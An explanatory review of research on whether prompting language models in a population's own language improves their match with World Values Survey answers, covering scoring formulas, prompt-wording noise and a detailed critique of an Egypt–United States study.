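# How the language of a prompt affects a language model's alignment with human values

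## What it means for a model to match a population's values

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text in reply to a user's text, which is called the prompt. People ask them about religion, family, politics and morals as well as facts, in dozens of languages. Researchers have known since at least 2022 that a model's answer to a question about values can change with the prompt language, which is the language of the question and its instructions. They still disagree about whether the answer moves closer to what speakers of that language believe.

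In an early study, *Assessing Cross-Cultural Alignment between ChatGPT and Human Societies*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT how important it is for an average Japanese person to have enough time for personal or home life, on a scale from 1 (of utmost importance) to 5 (of very little or no importance). When prompted in English, ChatGPT answered 1, with a justification that treated "ikigai" as a Japanese term for work-life balance. When prompted in Japanese, it answered 3 (of moderate importance). Both prompts named the same nationality, so the main difference was the language. The English and Japanese prompts produced the same answer on only 10 of the 24 questions in the set.

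To know which of the two answers is closer to the views of people in Japan, we have to ask people there. Does the prompt language change how well a model's answers fit a population? Which people do the models fit worst? And what would an experiment have to find to show that asking in the local language helps?

### Where a model's answers come from

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The model learns to reproduce, to some extent, the opinions that people usually express in such text, without anyone having to add them on purpose. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025) describes the result as a statistical prior over human opinions, meaning that some answers are more probable than others before any further training.

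Preference tuning comes next. Raters compare or grade the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more probable. The raters can be people or another AI system that works from written principles. According to Liu and colleagues, this stage shifts the prior towards the opinions in the preference data, so it matters who the raters are. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes a model from the AI company Anthropic that was trained mostly on English text. The human ratings came mainly from North Americans, whose demographics roughly matched the US census. A small set of written principles somewhat countered this US influence. Some encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the US, and others drew on the Universal Declaration of Human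 Rights.

An underrepresented group here is one whose members contribute little to the training text or the ratings relative to their number. It can be a country's whole population or part of it. In *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2024) expected a worse fit for a working-class person in Aswan, in southern Egypt, than for an upper-middle-class person in Cairo, because working-class people in Aswan leave fewer traces online.

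Many recent models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and not always in the language of the prompt. A model asked a question in Korean may reason in English for several paragraphs and then answer in Korean. This makes it harder to determine how asking in Korean affects the answer.

### Giving a survey to a model

The usual human benchmark is the World Values Survey (WVS), which has repeated its questions about beliefs and values in national samples since 1981. The Policy Institute at King's reports in *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world* that the survey has covered over 450,000 respondents in 120 countries. Most studies comparing models with people use the seventh wave, from 2017 to 2022. Liu and colleagues count 66 countries and regions in that wave, with more than 1,000 respondents in each. The organisers translate the questionnaire into every language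 that at least 15% of a country's population speaks as a first language, which came to more than 50 translations in the seventh wave. Researchers can therefore often give a model the same wording that respondents in Egypt or Vietnam heard. Fieldwork for an eighth wave began in January 2024, according to the EUI Library's *World Values Survey* page.

In a typical item, respondents say whether employers should prefer natives over immigrants when jobs are scarce. In another group of items, they rate how justifiable divorce, abortion or bribe-taking is on a scale from 1 to 10. Many of these questions are culturally sensitive, meaning that societies, or groups within one society, disagree strongly about them, or that some treat the subject as taboo. As *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) points out, survey teams in certain countries routinely leave out items on taboo subjects, so the benchmark may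 lack human data for some of the questions where a model is most likely to be wrong.

Getting an answer out of a model takes some decisions. A model assigns probabilities to possible next words, and researchers turn these into survey answers in several ways:

- They read off the probability of each option's letter or number and take the highest. Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026), in *Polyglots or Multitudes?*, do this.
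- They ask the same question repeatedly, with some randomness switched on, and average. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, put each question ten times in each language.
- They ask the model to write out percentages for all the options, as Liu and colleagues do.

They then compare the outcome with the survey and use one of several formulas to compute an alignment score, which usually ranges from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100.

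Small, irrelevant changes to a prompt can also alter the answer. Labat and colleagues put each question to their models in 5,760 versions, varying the order of the options, the use of letters or numbers, the final character of the prompt, and which of eight European languages it was written in. The most consistent model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, gave its most frequent answer in 59% of versions on average, compared with the 20% expected from picking at random among five options. Both the language and details such as the order of the options contribute to this variation. Researchers who ask each question only once per language therefore can't tell an effect of language from ordinary noise.

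Local-language prompting means asking in the main language of the population whose values are the benchmark, instead of in English. The main alternative is to name the country in the prompt. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways of doing that. The English prompts either only state where the user is from ("I am from Egypt"), request role-play ("Answer as if you are from Egypt") or request a prediction ("How do you think someone from Egypt would answer?"). Persona prompting adds more traits. AlKhamissi and colleagues, for example, told the model to answer as a person of a stated region, sex, age, social class, education level and marital status. Some researchers, including Wedgwood and colleagues, also use "persona" for role-play that specifies only a country.

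Prompting a model in a country's language can produce the opposite answer to naming the country. Durmus and colleagues used a survey question about whether people should be free to call publicly for violent protests, or whether the government should be able to prevent such statements. In the survey, 57% of respondents in Turkey chose prevention. The model gave the same answer when asked in English how someone from Turkey would respond, but it chose free speech when asked in Turkish with no country named. Evidently the model could produce the majority Turkish answer, but a prompt in Turkish wasn't enough to elicit it.

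Naming the country in the prompt can make the model overshoot. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, told interviewers that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. The model's default figure for that answer was 0.8%. Naming Russia raised it to 73.9%, which is further from the Russian figure than the default was.

### Consistency and match

Cross-lingual consistency is how often a model gives the same answer to the same question in different languages. Labat and colleagues call a fully consistent model a polyglot, like a person who speaks many languages but has one set of views. The opposite is a multitude, which behaves like several monolingual models, each with its own views. Current models differ a great deal in consistency. According to *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026), when models were asked about Swiss popular votes in German,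 French, Italian and Romansh, GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages 97.9% of the time and a Mistral model did so 50.0% of the time.

A model's value alignment with a population, or match for short, is how closely its answers fit those of a defined group of people. The target is normally the whole spread of opinion in the group. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) define it in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* as agreement with the distribution of judgments in a community, across many culturally sensitive situations. If 60% of a population agrees with a statement, a model that always agrees matches the majority but fits the population badly, because its answers leave out the other 40%.

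A model can have either property without the other. Suppose 80% of the speakers of language A agree that work is a duty towards society, and 30% of the speakers of language B agree. The figures below are invented, and each model's answer is the probability it gives to agreeing.

| | Language A | Language B | Same answer in both? | Average miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of speakers | 80% | 30% | | |
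| Model 1 | 55% | 55% | yes | 25 points |
| Model 2 | 80% | 30% | no | 0 points |
| Model 3 | 30% | 80% | no | 50 points |
| Model 4 | 65% | 45% | no | 15 points |

Model 1 gives the same answers in each language and fits neither population. Model 2 fits both, although its answers change with the language. Model 3's answers change as much as Model 2's but in the opposite direction, so it fits worse than Model 1. Model 4's answers change in the right direction, but the gap is 20 points where the survey has 50. This is compression, a model's tendency to estimate smaller differences between societies than surveys find. Vicario and colleagues found selective compression in OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini, whose answers placed many Western and non-Western countries closer together than the survey data do.

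A model can be consistent and well matched at once only where the populations themselves agree. Where they disagree, more of one means less of the other. (Which of the two people should want is a separate dispute, and the answer may differ between, say, medical facts and views on divorce.)

Model 3 shows why the common finding that "answers differ by language" is poor evidence, on its own, that a model matches a population's values. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, had 11 models write supporting, opposing and neutral texts on 14 political topics in 16 languages. The prompt language shifted where the neutral texts fell between the two sides, in a similar pattern across models. The researchers found no agreement beyond chance between this pattern and cultural values, though that doesn't rule out a weak link.

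### A language as a stand-in for a culture

Local-language prompting assumes that a language can serve as a proxy for its dominant culture, as AlKhamissi and colleagues openly state. A reasonable argument for this is that people who share a culture mostly write in one main language, so text in that language should reflect their views, and a prompt in that language should bring those views out.

Matching a model to a population is harder when many societies share a language. French is the language of France and also an official or working language in much of West Africa, and AlKhamissi and colleagues note that French output from France tends to get more weight than output from Senegal. Wedgwood and colleagues use Arabic to represent Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, Spanish to represent Argentina, Colombia and Mexico, and English to represent Great Britain, Kenya and the United States. A prompt in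 Arabic with no other cues doesn't indicate which country is meant. For such prompts, Wedgwood and colleagues compare the model with everyone the survey interviewed in that language. This is a fair comparison, but a good score for Arabic could hide a bad fit to an individual country.

Many societies also use several languages. The WVS questionnaire for Singapore, for example, exists in Chinese, English and other languages. Vicario and colleagues question the model in each of a country's survey languages and weight its answers by the share of interviews held in that language. This gives one number per country, but it averages over communities that may disagree with each other.

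People also write in languages other than their own, and some groups write more than their share of the text. AlKhamissi and colleagues observe that Egyptians may post their opinions in English, and those opinions then enter the English part of the training text. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein (2022), in *Probing Pre-Trained Language Models for Cross-Cultural Differences in Values*, point out that a small group of editors, unrepresentative of the population, writes each language's Wikipedia articles.

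Researchers can reduce the problem by choosing languages whose speakers live mainly in one country or a fairly narrow region. Arora and colleagues picked 13 such languages, including Greek, Korean and Vietnamese. The match between language and country is still rough. Bengali represents Bangladesh, for example, though many millions of Indians speak it too. The selection also leaves out English, Spanish, French and Arabic, the languages for which the assumption is weakest.

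### The first studies

The early results were mostly discouraging. Arora and colleagues tested three small multilingual models that fill in blanks rather than converse, using sentences such as one that could call time for personal or home life either important or unimportant. On the WVS questions, the models' answers differed significantly between 42% to 51% of country pairs, depending on the model, but the differences did not correlate significantly with the survey in any category of questions. Cao and colleagues found a more hopeful pattern in ChatGPT, whose answers for China, Germany, Japan and Spain each correlated better with the human scores when the prompt was in the local language than when it was in English. But each correlation was based on only six scores per country, and none was statistically significant. For China, the correlation rose from -0.77 in English to 0.54 in Chinese,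 but rewording the English prompt had already raised it to 0.32. Durmus and colleagues asked their model far more questions, 2,556 from the WVS and the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, in Russian, Chinese and Turkish. Translation changed some answers but did not make them resemble those of the language's speakers. In Russian, the model's answers were still closer to those of people in the United States, Canada and some European countries than to those of Russians. Bad translation probably doesn't explain this, because native speakers among the researchers checked the model's translations.

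## How agreement between a model and survey respondents is scored

Among the early studies, Cao and colleagues measured agreement with correlations, whereas Durmus and colleagues compared the distributions of answers. Testing whether a change of language brings a model closer to a population requires a numerical measure of closeness. Choosing one involves several decisions, some of which can change the score by more than a change of language does.

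### From questionnaire to answers

Researchers use only some of a survey's questions, because a model has no income, health or personal history to report. Liu and colleagues kept 144 WVS questions that ask for an opinion. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, kept 143 and reworded some, for example changing "your life" to "human life", so that models would refuse less often. The reworded questions differ slightly from the ones respondents heard.

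Asking many questions on varied topics helps make an agreement score more informative. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) had models answer a values questionnaire as if they were people from 65 countries. They grouped the countries by the six cultural dimensions that the questionnaire covers, such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy. When they used only a few of the dimensions, the groups matched the full grouping little better than chance, and the same was true of the human data. A good match on family values is therefore weak evidence of a match on religion or politics.

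To translate the prompts, Liu and colleagues took the questions from the official WVS translations, had GPT-4 translate the surrounding instructions, and checked GPT-4's translations by hand. Libovický used Google Translate, and native speakers then corrected the German and Czech translations against the official versions.

The method researchers use to get answers from a model matters a great deal. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compared three ways of having models answer for a particular group: next-word probabilities, stated percentages, and 30 answers written in a row.

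The first test of all three methods used a biased coin. The prompt gave the probability of heads, and the model had to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the ones in the prompt. When the model instead wrote out a sequence of 30 flips or stated a percentage, the results were much closer.

The method used to obtain a model's answers also affects its score on opinion questions. Meister and colleagues measured error as total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, so lower is better. GPT-4's error was 0.550 with next-word probabilities, 0.278 with 30 written answers and 0.229 with stated percentages. Giving every option an equal share would have produced an error of 0.363, so GPT-4 did much worse than an uninformed guess with the first method and clearly better with the other two. Durmus and colleagues used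 next-word probabilities, which may partly explain why they found no benefit from translation. Liu and colleagues chose stated percentages because of Meister and colleagues' results.

A high score from stated percentages may overstate how well a model's ordinary answers fit the population. The percentages measure what a model can report about a population's opinions, but someone who asks a chatbot whether divorce is justifiable doesn't get a table of percentages. Error was 21% higher for GPT-4 and 44% higher for Anthropic's Opus when the models wrote individual answers than when they stated the distribution.

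### Three formulas and a worked example

Once they have the answers, researchers compare them with the human data question by question and take the average. Three scores are common:

- Exact match is 1 if the model picks the same option as a particular respondent, and 0 otherwise.
- Partial credit is 1 − |model − human| / (options − 1), where "model" and "human" are the numbers of the options that each chose on an ordered scale.
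- Distribution match is 1 − Wasserstein distance / (options − 1), where the distance is between the model's whole distribution of answers and the population's.

AlKhamissi and colleagues use the first two, which they call the hard and soft metrics. On a four-option question, a model that answers 2 where the respondent answered 1 gets no credit under the hard metric and 0.67 under the soft one. If the options have no natural order, or the respondent said "don't know", the soft metric also gives credit only for an exact match.

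The third score comes from *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which used the Wasserstein distance to compare models with groups of survey respondents. This distance is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work means the share of answers moved times the number of steps they move. Total variation ignores the order of the options, so it counts a shift from "very important" to "rather important" as heavily as one from "very important" to "not at all important". On a four-option scale, the Wasserstein distance counts the second shift three times as heavily as the first. The formula leaves out refusals and divides the distance by its largest possible value, the number of options minus one.

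For ordered options, the distance is the sum of the gaps between the running totals of the two distributions. Suppose respondents split 50/30/15/5 over four options and the model splits 10/40/40/10.

| | Option 1 | Up to option 2 | Up to option 3 | Up to option 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents, running total | 50% | 80% | 95% | 100% |
| Model, running total | 10% | 50% | 90% | 100% |
| Uniform guess, running total | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |

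The gaps between the respondents and the model are 0.40, 0.30 and 0.05, so the distance is 0.75 and the score is 1 − 0.75/3 = 0.75. A uniform guess, with 25% on every option, has gaps of 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20. These also add up to 0.75, so the guess gets the same score without containing any information about the population. By total variation, the guess has a smaller error than the model, 0.30 against 0.40.

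Scores against individual respondents have a different weakness, because a model that has no information about each respondent scores higher by repeating a typical answer than by reproducing the variety of opinion. In this example, a model that always picks option 1 agrees exactly with 50% of respondents and earns an average partial credit of 0.75. A model that draws its answers at random in the true human proportions agrees exactly with only 36.5% and earns 0.695, although its distribution match is a perfect 1.

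### Why a high score needs a baseline

*Hypothesis Testing for Quantifying LLM-Human Misalignment in Multiple Choice Settings* (2025) argues that a middling distance between two distributions is hard to interpret without a baseline. In the study by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5 averaged 0.862 across countries, a seemingly high score that means little until we know what a model with no knowledge of any particular country would score.

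One baseline, from Liu and colleagues, is the average distribution of human answers over all countries. DeepSeek-R1 scored fairly well for Slovakia and Mongolia, but the global average fitted both countries better than the model did. A model can therefore score fairly well for such a country without any information specific to it.

Partial credit can also favor neutral answers. On a five-point scale, a model that always answers 3 is never more than two steps from any respondent, so it always gets at least 0.5 in partial credit. For example, if answers in one invented country split 60/20/10/5/5 percent across the scale and answers in another split 5/5/10/20/60, the neutral model scores 0.61 in both. A model that always answers 1 scores 0.81 in the first country and 0.19 in the second, for an average of 0.50. The neutral model has the higher average, even though it fits neither country well.

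*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that real models' answers for different countries lay close together, near the middle of the scale on nearly all of six cultural dimensions. The study concluded that measuring distance from the human data is not enough, and it also considers how far the answers for each country depart from the global average. AlKhamissi and colleagues address part of the problem by leaving out questions on which an Egyptian and an American with otherwise similar traits gave the same answer.

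A model may give vaguer answers in a language it handles less well, and this can raise its score. Suppose that the respondents split 50/30/15/5 as before and that the model's answers in English lean the opposite way, at 5/15/30/50, which scores 0.50. If its answers in the local language are uniform, the score rises to 0.75. A researcher could report a gain of 25 points (hundredths of the scale) from local-language prompting, although the model's answers have only stopped favoring any option.

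### What moves scores apart from values

Khan and colleagues tested how far the layout of a question can shift a model's answers. They asked five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered in surveys. Each question had four ordered options, listed either from most to least or from least to most, and the model had to reply with either the option's number or its full text. These changes don't alter the question's meaning, but on a scale from 0 to 1 they often shifted the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries in the human data. Reversing the options could therefore move a model's answers further than a typical country lies from the average.

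A language effect of three points is about a quarter of that shift, but the two are not directly comparable because Khan and colleagues measured movement in the answers, not in an alignment score. If a change of layout pushes every answer 0.11 in one direction, the score can rise by up to 11 points, fall by up to 11 or barely change, depending on where the respondents' answers lie. Still, a small difference in layout between two language versions could be enough to produce a three-point gain.

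Other researchers have also found large order effects. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that reversing the scale moved average answers by about 0.20, because the models leaned towards options late in the list. Its remedy is to reverse the order for half of the samples. In *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026) tested four families of models on the WVS and five other sets of questions, and counted how often a model gave its most frequent answer across versions of a question. The average was 91% when they paraphrased the instruction, about 80% when they changed the option labels or the layout, and 41% when they changed the order of the options. The 41% may overstate the problem, because the figure was only 49% even on factual questions, where a model that knows the answer should choose it wherever it appears. Under every other kind of change,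 answers to value questions were less stable than answers to factual ones, though the difference was tiny for near-synonyms.

Results also depend on whether the model has to take a side. Mazeika and colleagues had found that GPT-4o seemed to value the lives of people from some countries above others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o to compare saving a person from one country with saving a person from another, for every pairing of 11 countries. On a four-point scale without a midpoint, the model's answers ranked some countries above others. When they added "no preference" as a fifth option, the model chose it every time. Survey interviewers also have to decide whether to offer a midpoint, but a comparison between languages is only fair if both versions of the question offer the same options.

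Models may also answer differently when they write out their reasoning first. Khan and colleagues had models choose between pairs of cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking the models for two or three sentences of reasoning before the rating significantly changed their preferences on three of the six cultural dimensions.

Libovický gave survey questions in English, German and Czech to four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and compared their answers with those of respondents in the United States, the United Kingdom, Czechia, Germany, Iran and China. The models gave either a bare number or a step-by-step justification followed by a number. The software chose each next word either by always taking the most probable one or by drawing at random from the probable ones, which is closer to how people normally use chatbots.

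The main measure was the mean squared difference between the model's answers and a population's average answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. By this measure, Americans and Britons are 0.009 apart, and Germans and Iranians, the most distant pair, are 0.069 apart. A Mistral model that wrote out its reasoning in English was 0.022 from Americans when it sampled its words randomly, which is about as close as Western countries are to each other. When it always chose the most probable word, the distance was 0.188, more than twice that between Germans and Iranians.

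The prompt language had a smaller and less consistent effect. When Llama 3 answered with only a number, sampled at random, it came closest to German respondents with Czech prompts (a distance of 0.057), followed by English (0.073) and German (0.079). Adding written reasoning to the English prompts reduced the distance to 0.054, a bigger change than switching to either language. Across models and settings, Libovický found generally weak correlations between the scores and whether the prompt language matched the country. A language effect of a few points could therefore disappear or change direction under another reasonable setting.

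Libovický needed about 100 random runs before the squared difference stabilized, while most earlier studies had used between 1 and 10.

A model can also score well on average without reproducing how people's answers to different questions are correlated. People who want religion to play a larger role in society, for example, may also be more likely to say that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický compared these correlation patterns between countries and found distances of 0.64 to 0.95. The models, answering in English, were 1.17 to 2.13 from the American pattern. The Mistral setting with the low squared difference of 0.022 was at 1.62 because its answers to different questions were much more strongly correlated than people's are.

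Finally, a translation error can look like a cultural difference. If the word for "rather" in "rather important" is stronger in one language, a model may choose that option less often in that language, regardless of the values in its training text. Amayuelas and colleagues built their prompts from 1,770 short translated phrases, and an independent AI judge gave 88.9% of them its top mark for equivalence. Official WVS translations probably reduce this problem, since the respondents heard the same imperfect wording, but they don't cover the instructions that researchers add to their prompts.

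### When a small language effect can survive the noise

Khan and colleagues do not regard these evaluations as fundamentally invalid, and much of the noise matters less for a comparison between languages than for the score itself. If a model favours the last option equally strongly in English and Korean, this bias affects both scores and largely cancels out when the scores are compared. This works only if both versions present the options in the same way and the model's bias is similar in both languages.

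Averaging reduces random variation. Suppose that rewording a question typically moves its score by 0.20, an invented figure, and that these movements are independent across 144 questions. With one wording per language, the difference between two languages has a standard error of about 0.024. Liu and colleagues found a gain of about the same size when they switched from English to Chinese without naming a country, which raised the average score for China from 0.812 to 0.837. (They averaged over eight models, and the true noise may be smaller, so this doesn't show that their gain is an accident.) With ten wordings per language, the standard error falls to about 0.0075, and a gain of 0.024 would stand out clearly.

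Amayuelas and colleagues give the best evidence that a language effect can be detected even when prompt wording causes much more variation. In the texts their models wrote on political topics, 88% of the variation came from differences between prompts within the same language, topic and model. Turning off the randomness in the models' word choice didn't change that share, so the wording of the prompts was responsible. After they averaged over ten prompts, a pattern by language appeared. They could predict each model's pattern from the average of the other ten models, with a mean correlation of 0.61, but not after shuffling the language labels. Language accounted for 62% of the systematic variation and the choice of model for 12%.

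Rankings can also be more stable than the scores they are based on. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 224 everyday dilemmas, each with two defensible options, one more secular or more emancipative than the other. The models chose that option 57% of the time when acting for a user and 80% of the time when judging someone else's behaviour. The ranking of the models was still far more consistent across roles and topics than chance would produce, and for the 11 models that also answered in Russian, it was consistent across languages. It was less consistent in the middle, where some models moved by 9 to 14 places between roles.

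Didenko and colleagues kept the order of the options fixed, and the option they counted as secular or emancipative came second in 129 of the 141 dilemmas where they could identify it automatically. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look secular and emancipative. The study also had no human respondents, so a stable ranking of models can't show which model fits Russians better.

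Concrete dilemmas may be less sensitive to wording than questionnaires. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) used five versions of each prompt and found that scores on a 40-item values questionnaire varied by 9.3%, while decisions in scenarios varied by 2.5%. However, the WVS has national samples for its own questions but not for newly written scenarios.

A difference of a few points between languages is credible when researchers vary wording and option order in the same way in each language, and the difference is clearly larger than the spread between versions. It also has to be larger than a shift towards neutral answers would produce. Averaging across versions can't remove a translation error that they all share. Amayuelas and colleagues used only one translation of their phrases for all 11 models, so agreement between the models can't fully separate the effect of a language from the effect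 of the translator's word choices.

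## The Egypt and United States experiment

At a computational linguistics conference in August 2024, AlKhamissi and colleagues claimed that a model fits a population better when prompted in the population's main language, and that it fits worse for underrepresented groups and on culturally sensitive topics. Their study covered Egypt and the United States, and newer models have long since replaced the four it tested. It is still worth reading closely because the appendices are detailed enough to check how far the results support each claim.

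### Simulating 303 pairs of respondents

The seventh wave of the WVS interviewed 1,200 people in Egypt and 2,596 in the United States. AlKhamissi and colleagues selected 303 from each country, so that every Egyptian had an American counterpart who shared all six persona traits except region. With this matching, a model's better fit with Americans can't come from, say, a larger share of graduates in the American sample.

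For each person, the model received a description and a question. One prompt told it to imagine being a married, 46-year-old man from Fayoum in Egypt, with higher education, who considers himself lower middle class. The model had to reply with only the number of an option. The prompt also said that others would read the choice and that the goal was to convince them such a person had made it. All the prompts, in English and in Arabic, named the country. The experiment therefore measures the effect of using Arabic when the model already has a detailed persona, which may differ from the effect of using Arabic without one.

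The researchers used 30 of the survey's 259 questions. They didn't have the interviewers' exact wording, so they gave ChatGPT a short description of each question and its answer options and had it write four versions. They machine-translated these into Arabic, and native speakers corrected the translations. Each model answered each version five times, with some randomness, and the researchers used its most frequent answer. Each model gave 181,800 answers per country in each language.

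Some of ChatGPT's versions of the survey questions change their meaning. WVS respondents look at a list of groups and mention the ones they would not like as neighbours, so the recorded answers are "mentioned" and "not mentioned". ChatGPT turned one of these items into a question about whether the presence of neighbours of a different race is "not mentioned in your neighborhood". It turned a different survey question into one about whether the respondent is uncertain that immigration increases crime, apparently because "hard to say" is one of the survey's options. A model probably could not match people reliably on such questions in any language.

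The largest of the four models was GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The other three had 13 billion parameters each. Meta trained LLaMA-2-Chat mostly on English text. AceGPT-Chat is LLaMA-2-Chat with further training on Arabic and English, and mT0-XXL is a multilingual model trained on a more balanced mix of languages.

### Leaving out the answers that pairs shared

AlKhamissi and colleagues compare the model's answer for each persona with the answer of the real person the persona is based on, using exact match and partial credit. Their main results exclude every case in which the matched Egyptian and American gave the same answer, because those cases can't show whether a model distinguishes the two cultures.

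Excluding pairs who gave the same answer can widen the gap between a model's scores for the two countries. Suppose that 80% of Egyptians and 60% of Americans answer yes to a yes-or-no question, and a model always answers yes. Over all respondents, it matches 80% of the Egyptians and 60% of the Americans, a gap of 20 points. If the pairs are otherwise random, 44% of them disagree: in 32% of pairs only the Egyptian says yes, and in 12% only the American does. Among the pairs that disagree, the model matches 73% of the Egyptians and 27% of the Americans, a gap of about 45 points, even though it gives the majority answer in both countries.

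Two people can also disagree for reasons unrelated to their countries. Two Egyptians with the same six traits would often give different answers, and the exclusion leaves in these disagreements along with the cultural ones. The study doesn't report how well one Egyptian's answers predict those of another with the same traits, which would have been a useful comparison because no model could be expected to do much better.

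### A 3-point gain and a 16-point gap

The table gives each model's match with Egyptian respondents, on a scale from 0 to 100. The first three columns of figures are partial-credit scores that exclude the shared answers. The last column shows how much the score rises when they are included.

| Model | English | Arabic | Gain from Arabic | Gain in exact match | Gain with shared answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
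| GPT-3.5 | 47.1 | 50.2 | +3.1 | +5.1 | +0.8 |
| AceGPT | 46.2 | 49.5 | +3.3 | +1.8 | +3.2 |
| LLaMA-2 | 48.0 | 44.7 | −3.3 | −2.3 | −4.0 |
| mT0 | 45.2 | 46.7 | +1.5 | −1.7 | −0.7 |

GPT-3.5 and AceGPT aligned better with Egyptians on both measures when prompted in Arabic, and better with Americans when prompted in English. The claim that prompting in the local language improves alignment comes from these results.

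The gain from prompting in a population's own language is small compared with the difference between the countries. Averaged over both languages, GPT-3.5 scored 64.9 for Americans and 48.6 for Egyptians, a gap of 16 points. The gap is almost the same when each population's own language is used, with scores of 66.0 and 50.2. With English prompts for both, the gap is 19 points, so switching to Arabic for the Egyptians closed about a sixth of it.

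Including the shared answers reduces GPT-3.5's gap between the countries to 11 points and its gain from Arabic to 0.8 points. Arabic must have made GPT-3.5's fit worse in the cases that the main results leave out, unless the matched pairs agreed more than three quarters of the time, which seems unlikely. Arabic seems to have moved the model towards some answers that are more typical of Egyptians, but also away from some that Egyptians and Americans share. Both effects matter when judging how well a model represents Egyptians. AceGPT's gain is nearly the same with or without the shared answers. Averaged over the four models, the gain from Arabic is 1.2 points without the shared answers and −0.2 points with them.

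The other two models fit the claim poorly. LLaMA-2 did better in English for both countries. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute its weaker results in Arabic to a lack of Arabic training text. This is plausible, since *All Languages Matter* (2023) puts English at 89.7% of LLaMA-2's training text, and *Large Language Models Are Cross-Lingual Knowledge-Free Reasoners* (2024) infers that Arabic made up less than 0.005%.

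mT0 is harder to explain. It fitted Americans better in Arabic than in English, by 4.6 points of partial credit and 6.2 points of exact match. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest the "curse of multilinguality", the tendency of a model to do worse in each language when it has to fit many of them into a fixed number of parameters. That could account for low scores in English, but not for why Arabic prompts would bring out American views better. mT0's mixed result for Egyptians, with more partial credit and fewer exact matches, is what we'd expect if its answers drifted towards the middle of the scale in Arabic. GPT-3.5's exact match rose by more than its partial credit, so drift towards the middle probably doesn't explain its gain.

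AlKhamissi and colleagues give no margins of error. Each model gave hundreds of thousands of answers, but to only 30 questions, so the scores are less precise than they may look. If the effect of Arabic varied from question to question with a standard deviation of 15 points (an invented figure), the average gain would have a standard error of 2.7 points, and a gain of 3.1 points would be weak evidence. The study also doesn't report the score expected from guessing. Exact match with Egyptians ranged from 23% to 31% across models and languages, and picking at random among four options would give 25%. The number of options varied, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the models were poor at predicting how individual Egyptians would answer.

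### What further training in Arabic changed

AceGPT is LLaMA-2-Chat with further training on Arabic text, so comparing the two gives an idea of how that training affects a model's alignment. With Arabic prompts, AceGPT was 4.8 points closer to Egyptians than LLaMA-2-Chat on partial credit and 7.3 points closer on exact match. With English prompts, it was 3.2 points closer on exact match but 1.8 points further away on partial credit.

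AceGPT's fit with Americans was lower than LLaMA-2's by 9.4 points of partial credit in English and 11.2 in Arabic, which was more than its fit with Egyptians rose. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that the model lost some of its knowledge of American culture. It may also just have become less reliable. They measured how consistently each model answered the four versions of a question, on a scale from 0 (four different answers) to 100 (always the same answer). In English, LLaMA-2 scored 79 and AceGPT 62. Inconsistent answers would lower a good score, such as LLaMA-2's for Americans, more than one already close to guessing.

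Most of AceGPT's advantage in Arabic comes from how badly LLaMA-2 did in that language. Compared with LLaMA-2 prompted in English, AceGPT prompted in Arabic was only 1.5 points closer to Egyptians. With the shared answers included, it was 0.6 points further away on partial credit but 1.9 points ahead on exact match. Specialised models haven't clearly caught up with general-purpose ones since. When Wedgwood and colleagues asked models to predict answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, naming the country moved four general-purpose models closer to the respondents, by 0.036 to 0.121 on a scale from 0 to 1. It moved Jais-2-8B-Chat, a smaller model built for Arabic, 0.022 further away.

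### Which people and which topics

The models matched people better the higher their social class and education. They also matched men better than women, and older people better than younger ones. AlKhamissi and colleagues had expected a worse match for people who leave fewer traces online. The results for class and education agree with that expectation, but the age result is hard to reconcile with it, because older people generally write less online than younger ones.

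Some of these groups are very small. Of the 303 personas per country, 7 have lower education and 6 are under 20. The class groups are larger, with 25 lower-class, 90 working-class, 124 lower-middle-class and 64 upper-middle-class personas, so the class result is more reliable. The study's example of an underrepresented Egyptian was a working-class person in Aswan, but the sample includes only three people from Aswan, compared with 53 from Cairo.

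The main chart of group results averages over all four models, both languages and both countries. It therefore can't show whether Arabic prompts help working-class Egyptians more or less than upper-middle-class ones, or even whether the class gap exists in Egypt as well as in the United States. The appendices don't show this either, because they break down the group results only for GPT-3.5 with English prompts and split results by language only for topics. The study never tested whether local-language prompting reduces the disadvantage of underrepresented groups, though a reader of the abstract might well conclude that it does, because the claims about language and about groups appear together there.

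The evidence on individual topics is even weaker, because the 30 questions are split among seven themes, with two to eight questions each. GPT-3.5's better fit with Egyptians in Arabic came from the themes of social values, political interest and security. For Americans, the two languages gave nearly the same results except on migration, where English was slightly better.

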